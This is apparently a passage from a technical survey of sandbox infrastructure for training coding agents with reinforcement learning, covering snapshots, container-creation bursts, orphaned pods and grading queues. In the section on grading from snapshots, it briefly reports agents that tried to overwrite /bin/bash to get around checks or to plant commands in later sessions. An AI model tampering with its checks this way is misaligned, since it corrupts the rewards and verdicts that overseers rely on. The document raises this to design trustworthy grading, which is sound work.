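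DeltaBox takes a snapshot when the agent has finished an action and its process is idle. The process forks, and the copy freezes as a template. At the same time, DeltaBox freezes the writable file layer and adds a new one. Ordinary overlayfs can't change the layers of a file system in use because it fixes them at mount time, so DeltaBox uses an extended version. CRIU then saves the process to disk in the background, in case DeltaBox later has to remove the template to make room for others.

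Saving a snapshot in DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds on average and happens while the model generates its next command, so the agent doesn't wait. To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox switches back to the old layers and forks the template, which takes 1.86 milliseconds. If only the CRIU copy remains, restoring takes 9.29 milliseconds.

For comparison, Dong and colleagues ran two microVM platforms, E2B and CubeSandbox, on their own hardware with the same recorded searches. The figures for *AgentENV*, described below, come from its own developers.

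| System | Taking a snapshot | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| AgentENV | under 100 ms | under 50 ms |

DeltaBox is so much faster partly because it restores only a process inside a machine that is already running, while E2B and CubeSandbox restore an entire virtual machine. It can also make up to 64 copies of a prepared process at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. That speed would suit starting a GRPO group, but all the copies run in one microVM and share its kernel. Each copy gets a private view of the task repository, and Dong and colleagues state that files outside the repository are shared and not part of the snapshot.

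That seems a poor fit for rollouts where the agent has administrator rights. An agent that changes a system file or exhausts the machine's memory could disturb the other rollouts in its group. It also seems a poor fit for grading, because Amazon saw test runs change system and home directories. DeltaBox's speed is more useful for GRPO variants that branch from the middle of a rollout, which would otherwise have to repeat every earlier command.

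kvcache-ai's *AgentENV* gives each copy its own microVM. Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and released the code under the MIT licence, according to Open Source For You. The training used 51 million microVM sandboxes, as codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, reports from Moonshot's technical report.

AgentENV combines snapshots with lazy loading. It fetches image data on demand, keeps recently used data on local disk and discards the rest, so the image collection can be much larger than any node's disk. kvcache-ai reports 1.5 million images in production. Snapshots record only what changed in memory and on disk, and AgentENV saves them to object storage or a shared file system so that other nodes can restore them. DeepSeek also uses the block-storage code in AgentENV's repository to load disks for its microVMs.

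The project's overview gives a time of under 50 milliseconds but doesn't describe the test set-up, so the figure is hard to compare with the others. A restored machine may also exist well before anything in it responds. Dong and colleagues timed restores until the agent program responded, and the wait for that response made up 61% of E2B's time and 54% of CubeSandbox's. Without that wait, E2B would have taken about 165 milliseconds and CubeSandbox about 295.

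Amazon's tests also suggest that the virtual machine comes back faster than the software inside it, because first commands failed after CubeSandbox's 0.08-second starts. Amazon started new sandboxes from a template, while Dong and colleagues returned a loaded agent to earlier states, and this difference probably explains some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.64 seconds.

Saved memory offers little benefit at the start of a rollout for most of the trainers described so far. In Sandman, for example, the agent program runs outside the sandbox, so a new sandbox contains little more than a command server and a shell. Saved memory is more useful later in the rollout, when the agent may have started servers or a debugger. DSec uses it when another job takes over the GPUs during training. DSec either freezes the containers and moves their memory to disk, or saves the microVMs as snapshots and shuts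 them down. The next command resumes the sandbox, and the rollout continues where it stopped.

### Grading in a copy

A snapshot can serve as the grading container if the system takes it before the agent's first command and the agent cannot alter the stored copy. The trainer starts one sandbox per task, waits until it is ready and saves it. It then restores one copy for each rollout and another for each grading. For Amazon's usual learner step, with one grading per rollout, this would replace 64 cold starts with four cold starts and 64 restores. The trainer still has to transfer the patch from the agent's copy to the grading copy.

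The snapshot must not contain the hidden tests, or every rollout would start with them on disk. The grader has to add them after restoring its own copy of the snapshot. When agents build environments, DeepSeek similarly removes leftover files before saving the disk, because they might include the reference answer.

A copy of the agent's final state gives no such assurance. It keeps the leftover changes that a new grading container would discard, and if the snapshot covers memory, it also keeps the running processes. Huang and colleagues describe agents that tried to overwrite /bin/bash, the shell program, to get around checks or insert commands into later sessions. If a grader restored a sandbox where this had succeeded, it would run its tests through the altered shell, and its verdict would be no more trustworthy than one from the agent's own container.

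A copy of the final state is also useful when a test fails intermittently, because the grader can rerun the test from exactly the same state. DeltaBox takes a snapshot before running tests and restores it afterwards, so caches and temporary files from the tests don't affect the agent's next action. Anything the agent did before the snapshot can still affect the tests.

On Amazon's nodes, restoring a clean snapshot instead of creating a new container would save at most about four seconds per grading when the image is already on the node. A warm pool can save about as much time, but its waiting containers reserve processor cores and memory, while a stored snapshot mainly takes up disk space. If the snapshot is on another machine, the node has to fetch it or load it piece by piece, which brings back some of the delay of pulling an image.

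## What happens when thousands of containers are requested at once?

Caches and snapshots help each container start faster. But when a training run requests thousands of containers within seconds, the requests compete for the services that create containers. Those services can fail while most of the cluster's processor cores are still free.

### Why demand comes in bursts

A trainer fills all its rollout slots as soon as it starts. One of Amazon's runs started 64 trajectories within a second. When two runs began together, Yan and colleagues recorded 132 creation requests in one second, about 73 times the campaign's mean of 1.8 per second. One unit of DeepSeek's DSec platform creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, or 35 per second on average, but Huang and colleagues report peaks above 5,000 per second, more than 140 times the mean. A single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

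Requests for the same image also arrive together, usually within ten seconds in Amazon's trace, because all the rollouts in a GRPO group start from one task image. If the image isn't cached, several nodes may pull it at the same time.

Grading in separate containers adds to the load because a finished rollout can trigger two requests at nearly the same moment, one for its grading container and one for the next rollout's container. Rollouts that start together and hit the same time limit also need their grading containers at the same time.

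Synchronous training repeats the burst of container requests at every step, while demand in asynchronous training is smoother once the run is under way, at least until a job restarts or another joins the cluster.

### DeepSWE's daemon crash

DeepSWE's bursts of 512 containers, combined with bursts from parallel experiments, crashed the Docker daemon. Every container request on a machine goes through that one daemon, so adding processor cores would not have removed the bottleneck.

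The Kubernetes cluster that replaced this set-up used nodes with about 200 cores each and could grow beyond 1,000 cores. Together AI describes an autoscaler that adds nodes when pods have waited a short time for space and removes nodes that stay underused for about twenty minutes.

Autoscaling helps when a cluster is short of machines for minutes or hours. It can't do much about a burst that lasts seconds, because a new machine has to boot and download images before it can start containers. The Kubernetes API server is also a bottleneck, because every creation request goes through it even though the containers run on many nodes.

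### Limits that come before processor cores

The API server gets overloaded sooner if the trainer also uses it to run commands. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on a model that Prime Intellect trained, describes this design. Each command became an API request that the server logged and wrote to etcd, the cluster's database, which handles writes one at a time. With thousands of sandboxes running, the delay reached 2.5 seconds per command. Readiness reports also fell behind because the program that handled them processed pods one after another, so some sandboxes sat idle for seconds after booting. Prime Intellect now has each sandbox notify the training system directly.

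Stopping sandboxes uses API capacity too. Before building Sandman, Amazon's team used a hosted sandbox service that allowed 30 stop calls per second. When many rollouts recycled their sessions at the same time, stop calls reached about 117 per second, and trajectories timed out. The 117 included retries, and some sessions received 8 to 13 stop calls each.

Admission webhooks are another shared limit. One of Amazon's evaluations sent requests without a rate limit and disrupted admission for other jobs as well as its own. The webhook service had a single replica with 384 MiB of memory, and the team replaced it with three replicas of 1 GiB each. In a later campaign, 39,834 of 40,039 logged sandbox failures were pod-creation errors. The error logs the team sampled pointed to webhooks that the API server couldn't reach.

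Pods can also run out of network addresses. While Amazon was scaling up to nearly 12,000 sandboxes, 19% to 25% of pods failed their first address assignment for about two hours. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence independently had the same problem, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) identifies address assignment as the main limit on scaling the team's sandboxes. Both teams used Amazon's managed Kubernetes service with Amazon's network plugin, so this limit may matter less on other clouds.

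A node often runs out of memory before it runs out of cores. One of Amazon's node types has 96 cores and 192 GiB of memory. If each sandbox reserves 2 cores and 8 GiB, the cores are enough for 46 sandboxes but the memory for only 21, which leaves more than half the cores unreserved. The K2 Team fits more sandboxes on each node by reserving less for each one than the sandbox is allowed to use. However, Kubernetes may evict a sandbox that exceeds its reservation, and the trainer then has to handle a rollout whose environment has disappeared.

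### Pacing and retries

The simplest remedy is to send requests more slowly. Sandman uses a *token bucket*, which holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens per second. Each creation request takes one token, or waits if the bucket is empty. If N requests arrive together and N is larger than b, sending them all takes at least

(N − b) / r seconds.

Sandman limits each client to 20 requests per second by default, so one client takes up to 50 seconds to send 1,000 requests. This delay is worthwhile if it prevents failures that would take longer to recover from. However, Sandman has no limit that covers all jobs, so ten jobs that each stay within 20 requests per second can still send 200 per second in total.

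The Agent Sandbox project's reinforcement learning guide recommends filling warm pools in waves of at most 1,000 sandboxes, waiting until each wave is ready before starting the next. Unlike a fixed rate, this method slows down automatically when the cluster does, but a few slow pods can hold up the next wave. *K2-Horizon* also describes admitting rollouts in waves when a large batch starts.

Some requests will fail even with pacing. Sandman retries up to 30 times when the API server is too busy or a webhook times out. The wait grows after each failure (*backoff*) and includes a random amount (*jitter*) so that clients that failed together don't all retry at once. Retries also need tokens from the bucket, so they can't push the client over its limit.

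Google's tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* says the latency of creating a container for every task makes high-frequency training "impossible", and it recommends starting sandboxes in advance. That claim seems too strong for long coding rollouts, since Amazon's runs used millions of new containers. A start-up time of several seconds would matter much more in the tutorial's own example, which runs one short script per sandbox.

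### Spreading containers or packing them together

Sandman spreads its pods across nodes to avoid using up the spare addresses on a few of them. The number of Sandman pods on any two nodes should differ by at most two, but the scheduler can break this rule if necessary.

Yan and colleagues tested spreading with two batches of 1,000 pods, each created at 10 per second on a cluster with 375 eligible nodes.

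| | Spread | Default placement |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes used | 375 | 72 |
| Most pods on one node | 3 | 65 |
| Pods that failed their first address assignment | 0 | 254 |
| 99th-percentile time from creation to Ready | 8 s | 57 s |
| Median wait, including the pacing queue | 56.2 s | 61.8 s |

Every pod eventually became Ready. The median wait hardly changed because pacing accounted for 50 seconds of it in both batches. Spreading mainly helped the slowest pods, which can hold up a group or a synchronous batch.

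The test is weak evidence for the size of the effect because it compared only one pair of batches. The spread batch ran first and the default batch three minutes later, and conditions on the shared cluster may have changed in between. The team had planned twelve batches but stopped after two under a rule protecting other jobs on the cluster. Image pulls can't explain the result because they favoured default placement, whose nodes all had the image, while 263 nodes in the spread batch had to pull it. Other measurements by the team also found more address failures on nodes that received many new pods, so the direction of the effect is believable.

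The K2 Team removed all its bottlenecks in sandbox creation by placing sandboxes with the same image together. It ran 4,000 sandboxes with 32 rollouts per task, or about 125 tasks, so this packing could greatly reduce image pulls. But when the team did the same for data generation, the heaviest sandboxes ended up on a few nodes and overloaded them. Packing seems most useful when each task has many rollouts and image pulls are the bottleneck, provided the nodes have enough spare addresses and memory.

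DeepSeek has to spread load without a central scheduler that has exact, current information about every machine. If several schedulers picked the least-loaded machine from the same slightly outdated list, they would all pick the same one. DSec avoids this by sampling machines at random. Each scheduler also counts its own recent placements before they appear in the shared load report. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that demand later grew to millions of concurrent sandboxes. DeepSeek handles this by dividing its machines into separate units. This works because placement can tolerate outdated information as long as each machine enforces its own limits.

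### Connecting directly to each pod

Creating extra Kubernetes objects for each sandbox makes a burst larger. When Amazon's team still used a Service for every agent slot, it once created 1,000 Services without pacing, and 241 failed. Kubernetes gives each new container a set of environment variables for every Service in its namespace. Amazon's namespace at one point had 3,255 Services, mostly from another group of agents, so each container received about 23,400 variables.

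Sandman now turns off those variables. It connects to pods by address, so the cluster has fewer objects to create. Prime Intellect also connects directly to pods, but it finds their addresses through DNS, which translates names into addresses. The DNS records for thousands of short-lived pods changed quickly enough to overwhelm a standard server, so the team had to build a faster DNS set-up.

### The 10,000-request comparison

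Yan and colleagues compared Sandman with three open-source systems by having 16 client processes request 10,000 sandboxes together. The systems that create Kubernetes pods ran one at a time on the same 40 nodes, with images already cached. Each sandbox reserved only a quarter of a core and 1 GiB of memory. The measured times include waiting in the clients' queues and end when a sandbox completes its first command.

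| System and configuration | Usable sandboxes | Time for half | Time for all | Left when clients exited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman, default | 10,000 | 116 s | 308 s | 0 |
| agent-sandbox, default | 1,124 | – | – | 2,570 |
| agent-sandbox with retries | 6,459 | – | – | 2,913 |
| agent-sandbox with retries and pacing | 10,000 | 224 s | 576 s | 0 |
| agent-sandbox with retries, pacing and spreading | 10,000 | 198 s | 547 s | 0 |
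| OpenSandbox with pacing | 5,552 | – | – | 2,502 |
| CubeSandbox with first-command retries | 8,860 | – | – | 61 |

The agent-sandbox rows are probably the most useful part of the table because they show what each remedy added. Retries alone recovered many requests, but only the configurations with pacing delivered all 10,000 sandboxes. Spreading then saved another 29 seconds, although that difference comes from single runs. Sandman needed the same remedies. One of its earlier configurations, which sent up to 200 requests per second without retries, delivered only 4,087 sandboxes.

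Sandman finished in 44% less time than the tuned agent-sandbox. As in the smaller tests, Amazon's team had tuned its own system more, and most configurations ran only once. Agent-sandbox also had a lower rate limit of 53 sandboxes per second, compared with a combined 320 for Sandman's 16 clients. That lower limit alone would account for about 189 of agent-sandbox's 547 seconds.

The gap looked much smaller in repeated runs without network guards. Sandman took 237 to 282 seconds over three runs. Agent-sandbox took 259 to 301 seconds over four runs when a single client process sent all the requests, far less than the 547 seconds it took with 16 processes. These results suggest that the two systems can deliver a full burst in about the same time, but that agent-sandbox handled many simultaneous clients less well.

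Sandman still delivered the first half of the sandboxes sooner in the repeated runs, in 100 to 104 seconds compared with 241 to 275. An asynchronous trainer can benefit from this because each rollout starts when its own sandbox arrives. A synchronous trainer gains less because it has to wait for the slowest rollout.

The results for OpenSandbox and CubeSandbox may reflect Amazon's installation more than the software. OpenSandbox's management server restarted twice during its run. CubeSandbox ran on separate nodes inside nested virtual machines, again with its readiness check switched off.

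The differences nearly disappeared at a more typical size. In a test with 1,024 sandboxes and real coding images, Sandman delivered them all in 33.0 seconds, agent-sandbox in 35.6 and OpenSandbox in 32.0, with no failures. An open project about the size of DeepSWE, which uses 512 containers per iteration, probably shouldn't choose between these systems based on the 10,000-request test.

### Orphaned sandboxes

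A burst can also leave behind sandboxes that no rollout is using. Suppose a trainer's request for a sandbox times out. If the API server has already accepted the request, the pod starts anyway, while the trainer retries and gets a second pod. The orphaned first pod holds memory and an IP address that other requests need. Those requests then take longer, more of them time out, and the retries create more orphans.

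In one of Amazon's stress tests, a job created 13,516 rollout pods, but its manager deleted only 7,612. The other 5,904 remained until Kubernetes removed them at the end of the job. At least 4,181 of these were surplus, even allowing for pods still in legitimate use.

Sandman prevents this by making one component, the provider, responsible for each pod until that pod is gone. If the caller stops waiting, the provider still waits for the pod to be created, then deletes it unless the warm pool keeps it for later use. Sandman retries any deletion that fails or whose confirmation is lost.

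The API server can also return an error after storing the pod, which is harder to handle. The provider can't assume that the pod doesn't exist, but deleting any pod with the expected name is dangerous because it might belong to someone else. A simple rule of deleting after every error removed another owner's pod in all 40 trials where that pod had the expected name. Sandman instead puts a unique identifier in each request and deletes the pod only if the identifier matches.

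If the trainer itself dies, it can't run this cleanup, so Sandman records the trainer's pod as the *owner* of its sandboxes. Kubernetes deletes the sandboxes after that pod is deleted. But Sandman doesn't regularly search for sandboxes without an owner, so a leak that the team hasn't anticipated could go unnoticed.

In a test that started 300 creations per system and cancelled many of them at random times within ten seconds, Sandman and agent-sandbox left nothing behind, while OpenSandbox left 191 sandboxes after 215 cancellations. Those sandboxes would normally have disappeared after ten minutes, but Amazon had raised their maximum lifetime to four hours. A short fixed lifetime could cut off a coding agent's rollout, though, since the median container on DeepSeek's platform lives for 17.4 minutes and 1% last more than three hours. DSec's example configuration instead uses an idle timeout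 of five minutes, which can remove abandoned sandboxes without limiting the length of an active rollout.

Large trainers can also lose track of sandboxes when they split the work among several processes. The K2 Team found that a cancellation reached only one of its worker processes, so the team now sends each cancellation to all of them. Agent Sandbox labels everything with the ID of its run so a separate cleanup program can remove what a crashed run left behind. By default, it also shuts down a run that has more than 1.5 times the expected number of live sandboxes. According to the guide, such an excess could arise without any cancelled requests in versions up to 0.5.3, where parallel workers relied on outdated counts and created about 17,000 pods when the target was 8,000.

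## How is grading queued apart from the rollouts?

In the simplest trainers, the worker that ran the rollout also grades it. Other trainers put finished rollouts in a queue for separate workers, here called *graders*, to grade.

### One worker per rollout

In the simple design, each worker starts a rollout container, runs the agent, grades the patch and then begins the next rollout. The number of workers limits how many rollouts can be in progress, so a worker waiting for a container or a test suite takes up a place that another agent could have used.

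In an invented example, a trainer has 64 workers, and each rollout takes one minute to start, six minutes to run and two minutes to grade. On average, only 43 workers are running an agent, and the trainer finishes about 7 rollouts per minute. If the GPUs can serve 64 agents at once, they could support almost 11 rollouts per minute. The start of a batch is worse, because the GPUs are idle for a minute while all 64 workers start containers.

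Adding workers only partly solves this. With 96 workers, 64 would be running agents on average, but sometimes all 96 would be running agents at once, which might overload the GPUs, and at other times all 96 would be requesting containers.

NVIDIA's February 2026 description of its coding environment in NeMo Gym suggests that the environment uses the simple design. For each rollout, the environment submits one task to Ray, a framework that distributes Python work across machines. Ray's SPREAD policy places these tasks across the GPU nodes, so 512 rollouts on 16 nodes means 32 per node. Each task handles the rollout's two Apptainer containers, first the agent's and then the one for the tests.

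This arrangement runs on the processor cores that come with the GPU nodes, so NVIDIA doesn't need a separate cluster for grading. A waiting worker wastes little if those cores would otherwise be idle. But the tests share the nodes with the training software, and NVIDIA expects that more complex tasks may eventually need too many cores for this arrangement to work.

### A pool for each stage

ProRL Agent, another NVIDIA system that is now part of NeMo Gym, has separate pools of workers for starting containers, running the agent and grading, and each pool has its own queue. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL Agent*, separate these stages because they need different resources. Starting a container mostly involves waiting for disks and the network, while running the agent depends on the GPUs. Grading takes milliseconds for a maths answer but can take several minutes for a full test suite.

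1. The trainer sends a task to the ProRL Agent server over HTTP.
2. An initialisation worker starts the container and puts the job in the run queue.
3. A run worker drives the agent until it finishes. The server then frees the container and puts the job in the evaluation queue.
4. An evaluation worker computes the reward, and the server returns it to the trainer with the trajectory.

The pools can differ in size. In the invented example above, 64 run workers would need about 11 initialisation workers and 22 evaluation workers to keep up. The GPUs would then have close to 64 agents to serve at all times, instead of 43.

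Freeing the container before evaluation lets a patch wait in the queue without holding memory or processor cores. Amazon's current trainer instead keeps the rollout container until grading ends, so a long grading queue also ties up many rollout containers.

Separate queues also require more careful time limits. If a job's timer kept running while it waited for a grader, a good rollout could time out just because the queue was busy, so ProRL Agent pauses the timer between stages. *LEGO-RL* sets a limit for each stage instead of one for the whole rollout, because set-up and grading are usually short but occasionally very slow.

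The trainer can cancel jobs it no longer needs. The server marks a cancelled job as discarded, so workers skip it when it reaches the front of a queue, and closes the job's container if one is running. Cancellation is especially useful with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Zhang and colleagues use. DAPO drops every group whose rewards are all equal, so the number of groups the trainer will have to run can't be known in advance. The trainer keeps adding jobs until it has enough groups with unequal rewards, then stops the surplus jobs. Unfinished jobs can continue in the next iteration.

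Zhang and colleagues measured throughput while training a 14-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. The complete system finished 0.37 task instances per second. Throughput fell to 0.25 without the load balancer that distributes work among the model servers, to 0.29 with a slower way of running shell commands, and to 0.30 when the trainer waited for every job to finish instead of cancelling the surplus.

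None of these tests compares the three pools with a single worker per job, so the paper doesn't show how much the separate queues contribute. The cancellation result is the most relevant to grading. It suggests that dropping unneeded work raised throughput by about 23%, although the cancelled jobs could have been at any stage.

### SkyRL-Agent's dispatcher

SkyRL-Agent, a training framework from the University of California, Berkeley, and the software company Anyscale, is a more direct comparison. It also divides each rollout into initialisation, agent run and reward calculation (Cao, Li and colleagues, *SKYRL-AGENT*, 2025). A component called the dispatcher decides when each stage runs, and users can choose among three scheduling policies.

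- *Async Batch* starts every rollout at once. This suits tasks with cheap set-up and grading, such as answering questions with a search engine.
- *Async Batch (Bounded)* limits the number of rollouts in progress, and each one keeps its place through all three stages. This is essentially the one-worker design.
- *Async Pipeline* gives each stage its own queue with its own maximum length, so some rollouts can be starting or waiting for tests while others use the GPUs.

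Async Pipeline was about 1.55 times as fast as Async Batch (Bounded) when training a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. The test ran 512 rollouts, eight for each of 64 tasks, on 16 H100 GPUs. GPU utilisation stayed around 90% throughout generation with Async Pipeline but dropped repeatedly with Async Batch (Bounded).

This is good evidence that separating the stages helps, though the size of the gain depends on the baseline. A larger bounded pool would have left the GPUs idle less often but put more load on the service that runs the containers. The utilisation figures also cover only the generation phase. If the 1.55-fold speedup also covers only that phase, and updating the policy took a quarter of the original step time, the whole step would be about 1.36 times as fast.

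Cao and colleagues also report that they trained their agent in 4,601 H100-hours, compared with 9,180 for DeepSWE, and that it scored somewhat higher in the same simple test set-up. The difference in H100-hours is weak evidence of the dispatcher's effect, because they also used a different training recipe and gave the agent a better code-search tool during training.

### Starting each grading as soon as possible

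Separate graders help most when they can start before the rest of the batch has finished. The ROLL Flash training system, described in *Part II* (2025), starts computing the reward as soon as a trajectory is complete, while other rollouts continue. *RollPacker* (2025) does the same in a synchronous trainer. Its learner still waits for the whole batch, but most of the grading is already done when the last rollout ends.

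The trainer can then add another queue after grading, for complete groups that are ready for the learner. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses this design to train a model on machine-learning engineering tasks. Over 40 matched steps, the average step took 50.8 minutes, compared with 97.0 minutes for a synchronous version that waited for every job in the batch. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of slow agents and slow grading, so grading's share of the 46-minute reduction is unknown.

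A queue of finished groups could also favour easy or quickly failing tasks, since those reach the learner first. This hardly happened in two of the *Frontis-MA1* runs, where the number of times the learner used each task stayed within two steps of the median.

### Sending rewards to serverless workers

A fixed set of graders may be idle for most of a step and then overloaded at the end. *RollArt* avoids this by sending reward computations to a *serverless* platform, which starts workers when requests arrive and removes them when demand falls. The trainer makes a remote call for each finished trajectory and continues with other rollouts without waiting for the result.

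In one coding run, the system's developers reserved four of 32 GPUs for a language model that judged the trajectories, but those four were busy only 7.4% of the time.

One test of serverless workers ran three mathematics jobs together on 16 GPUs, with eight reserved for training. In the first set-up, four of the other eight GPUs generated rollouts and four ran the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model. In the second, all eight of those GPUs generated rollouts and the judge ran on the serverless platform. Average GPU utilisation rose from 6% to 88%, and the rollout phase fell from 158 seconds to 77. Each remote call added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most.

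The drop to 77 seconds is about what doubling the GPUs that generate rollouts should produce. Moving the judge to the serverless platform made the doubling possible, but the 16-GPU total leaves out the platform's own hardware. The experiment shows that reserving GPUs for an occasional job is wasteful and that remote calls can add little overhead.

It doesn't show that serverless workers are a good way to run test suites. Test suites rarely need a GPU, so moving them to serverless workers wouldn't free any GPUs for rollouts. Each worker would also need the task image, and a platform that removes idle workers may have to fetch the image again for the next burst. A 17-second wait for an image matters much more than 0.01 seconds for a call.

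### Testing while the agent is still working

Tests can also start before the agent submits anything. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout a second sandbox, the *shadow sandbox*, which starts in the same state as the agent's.

1. After each action, the system compares hashes of the repository from before and after.
2. If the repository has changed, the action joins the shadow sandbox's queue.
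3. The shadow sandbox repeats the queued actions in order and runs the tests after each one. Each such run is a *probe*.
4. When the agent finishes, the trainer waits for any remaining probes.

The main purpose is to work out which actions helped. An ordinary reward is the same for a whole trajectory, even if the agent fixed the bug at turn 20 and broke something else at turn 40. For bug-fixing tasks, SWE-MILE scores the repository after each probe as

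V = p − 0.1 × [any pass-to-pass test broken] − 0.5 × b

where p is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that now pass and b is the fraction of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. An action that raises V gets extra credit, and one that lowers it gets a penalty. When Cui and colleagues removed this part of the method, the trained model's average score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

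Because the tests ran during the rollout, most of the time they took added no delay. The averages below come from a training run with 9,600 rollouts and 38,330 probes.

| Part of the process | Average time |
|---|---|
| Model generation, per rollout | 326.6 s |
| Repeating an action, per probe | 1.8 s |
| Running the tests, per probe | 7.3 s |
| Final tests, per rollout | 8.9 s |
| Extra wait for the shadow sandbox, per rollout | 2.1 s |

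Each rollout had about four probes, which took about 36 seconds in total but delayed the end of the rollout by only 2.1 seconds. Text generation took over five minutes, which left plenty of time to run the probes while the model was generating.

Longer tests would be harder to finish while the rollout is still running. If each test run took 73 seconds instead of 7.3, the shadow sandbox would be busy for about five minutes of a rollout lasting a little over six. An edit shortly before the end could then leave several probes unfinished, and the extra wait after the rollout would be much longer.

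The method also doesn't remove the final grading, which still takes 8.9 seconds. This grading needs a clean container even when the last probe has already tested the finished code, because the shadow sandbox has run the agent's commands and several rounds of tests.

Each rollout requires about five test runs and two sandboxes, instead of one of each. Cui and colleagues used the lightweight sandboxes from SWE-MiniSandbox on the training nodes, where processor cores were otherwise idle. Doing the same with full containers on a busy cluster would add more overhead.

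### How many graders are enough?

*Little's law* gives a first estimate. Over a long period, the average number of jobs in a system is

L = λ × W

where λ is the average number of jobs arriving per second and W is the average time each job spends there.

NVIDIA's coding runs had 512 rollouts per step, and the fastest steps took around 20 minutes, so an average of 0.43 rollouts finished per second in those steps. If grading takes 66 seconds, including starting the grading container, then an average of 0.43 × 66, or about 28, graders are busy at once. The 66 seconds is an assumption, not a measurement from NVIDIA.

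Twenty-eight graders are too few. The average is 28.2, so 28 graders would slowly fall behind even if rollouts finished at regular intervals. Bursts would cause much longer delays. If all 512 rollouts finished together, 28 graders would need about 20 minutes to grade them, which is as long as the step itself.

The table compares two extremes. In the second column, rollouts finish independently at random times, and grading times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 66 seconds, as in the standard queueing formula. In the third column, all 512 rollouts finish at once.

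| Graders | Average wait with random finishes | Time to grade 512 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | keeps growing | 20.1 min |
| 32 | 6.5 s | 17.6 min |
| 40 | 0.1 s | 14.1 min |
| 128 | almost none | 4.4 min |
| 512 | none | 1.1 min |

A few extra graders remove nearly all the waiting when rollouts finish at random times, but they hardly help when rollouts finish in a burst. Substantially reducing the wait after a burst requires a pool several times larger. Asynchronous training should usually be closer to the second column, and synchronous training to the third.

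A pool of 128 graders would be busy only 22% of the time on average. If the graders are containers that wait between jobs, they tie up a lot of compute while idle. Much less is tied up if 128 is only a limit on how many grading containers the trainer may start on demand, but a burst of grading jobs then puts more load on the cluster's container-creation services.

The number of graders needed falls in direct proportion to grading time. *RollPacker* records the longest time any correct answer has taken on each test case, then stops later answers that take longer and gives them a reward of zero. This saves time on programs that hang, but it could also reject a correct program that runs slowly.

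### A pool that was too small

In one of Amazon's experiments, Yan and colleagues used an undersized pool. They limited it to 32 grading containers, with up to 16 of them ready for use, and let it create only 0.3 new ones per second. The training runs had 64 rollouts in progress. Of the gradings, 50.9% had to wait for a new container, and the median wait among those was 38.6 seconds.

The slow refill was probably as much a problem as the limit of 32. If 32 rollouts finished together and 16 containers were ready, creating the other 16 at 0.3 per second would take 53 seconds, not counting startup time. More room in the pool would not have shortened that wait.

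With the pool, the median time to acquire a grading container rose from 5.5 seconds to 7.8, while the mean rose from 7.2 to 20.3, so a team that watched only the median could easily have missed the queue.

### Which patch should go first?

A simple queue grades patches in the order they arrive. That order can be poor for GRPO, where trajectories wait for the rest of their group. Grading the last patch in a group of eight releases all eight trajectories, while grading the first patch in another group releases none.

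Grading order can matter a lot after a burst. Suppose all 512 rollouts in NVIDIA's 16 groups of 32 finish together, and each of 32 graders takes 66 seconds per patch. If the graders take patches in random order, the first complete group will probably appear after about 16 minutes, because each group is likely to have at least one patch near the end of the queue. If they finish one group before starting the next, they complete a group every 66 seconds. Both orders take 17.6 minutes in total.

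With the second order, an asynchronous learner could start much earlier, but a synchronous learner would gain nothing because it needs all 16 groups before it can start. Starting the longest gradings early does help a synchronous learner, because a slow test suite is then less likely to begin just as everything else is finishing. Cao and colleagues suggest a priority rule of this kind, based on the number of tests, but as a possible extension that isn't part of their measured speed-up.

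A grading queue that prioritizes nearly complete groups needs some limit on how long other patches can wait. Otherwise, a steady supply of almost finished groups could keep delaying a group whose rollouts arrive slowly, and the learner would train on less data from the harder tasks.

### When to stop accepting work

If rollouts keep finishing faster than the graders can test their patches, the queue grows and each new patch waits longer. The trajectories also become staler while they wait.

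Little's law also gives a reasonable maximum length for the queue. With 32 graders and 66 seconds per grading, the pool finishes about 0.48 patches per second, so the queue should hold at most 87 patches to keep the wait under three minutes. If grading suddenly takes twice as long, the limit should fall to about 43, so a limit on expected waiting time is more robust than a fixed limit on queue length.

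The trainer also needs a rule for when the queue is full. The usual one is *backpressure*, which slows the earlier stages, in this case by delaying new rollouts. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the length of its queue for backpressure and to estimate how far its training data has fallen behind the policy. That queue holds samples waiting for the learner, but the same method would work for patches waiting for a grader.

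Backpressure takes effect slowly because rollouts already in progress still finish and need grading. With 512 rollouts running, a limit of 87 can't prevent a long queue if they all finish together. The trainer would have to stagger their starts or allow more graders during the burst.

A system can also send overflow gradings elsewhere, but this can undo the limit's protection. In Amazon's experiment, workers created a grading container directly when the pool returned certain errors, even if the pool was full. These containers handled 4.3% of the gradings and bypassed the pool's limits on size and on the rate of new containers. The few extra containers did no obvious harm there, but with many jobs on the same cluster, this fallback would add the most requests when the cluster was busiest.

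## How much GPU time is lost waiting for containers and tests?

In three of Amazon's training campaigns, the learner's GPUs spent 65% to 78% of their time waiting for training data. In the runs where Amazon traced the waits, starting new grading containers accounted for about 5% to 7% of the learner's time, and running one test suite per patch accounted for roughly another 10%. Grading usually takes far less time than the agent's work, but it is the last step before an update, so it can delay training more than its average duration suggests.

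### Idle inference GPUs and an idle learner

The inference GPUs, which generate the agents' text, are idle or run well below capacity when too few agents are ready to generate their next command, for example because many containers are still starting. The learner's GPUs are idle when there aren't enough graded groups for an update. A training run can have either problem without the other.

In two asynchronous *LEGO-RL* runs, the learner waited for 40.8% of the training time with the OpenHands agent program and 66.1% with Claude Code. The wait didn't come from a shortage of rollouts in progress, since the median share of idle rollout slots was zero. But an occupied slot doesn't guarantee a busy GPU, because its rollout may be waiting for a container or a command.

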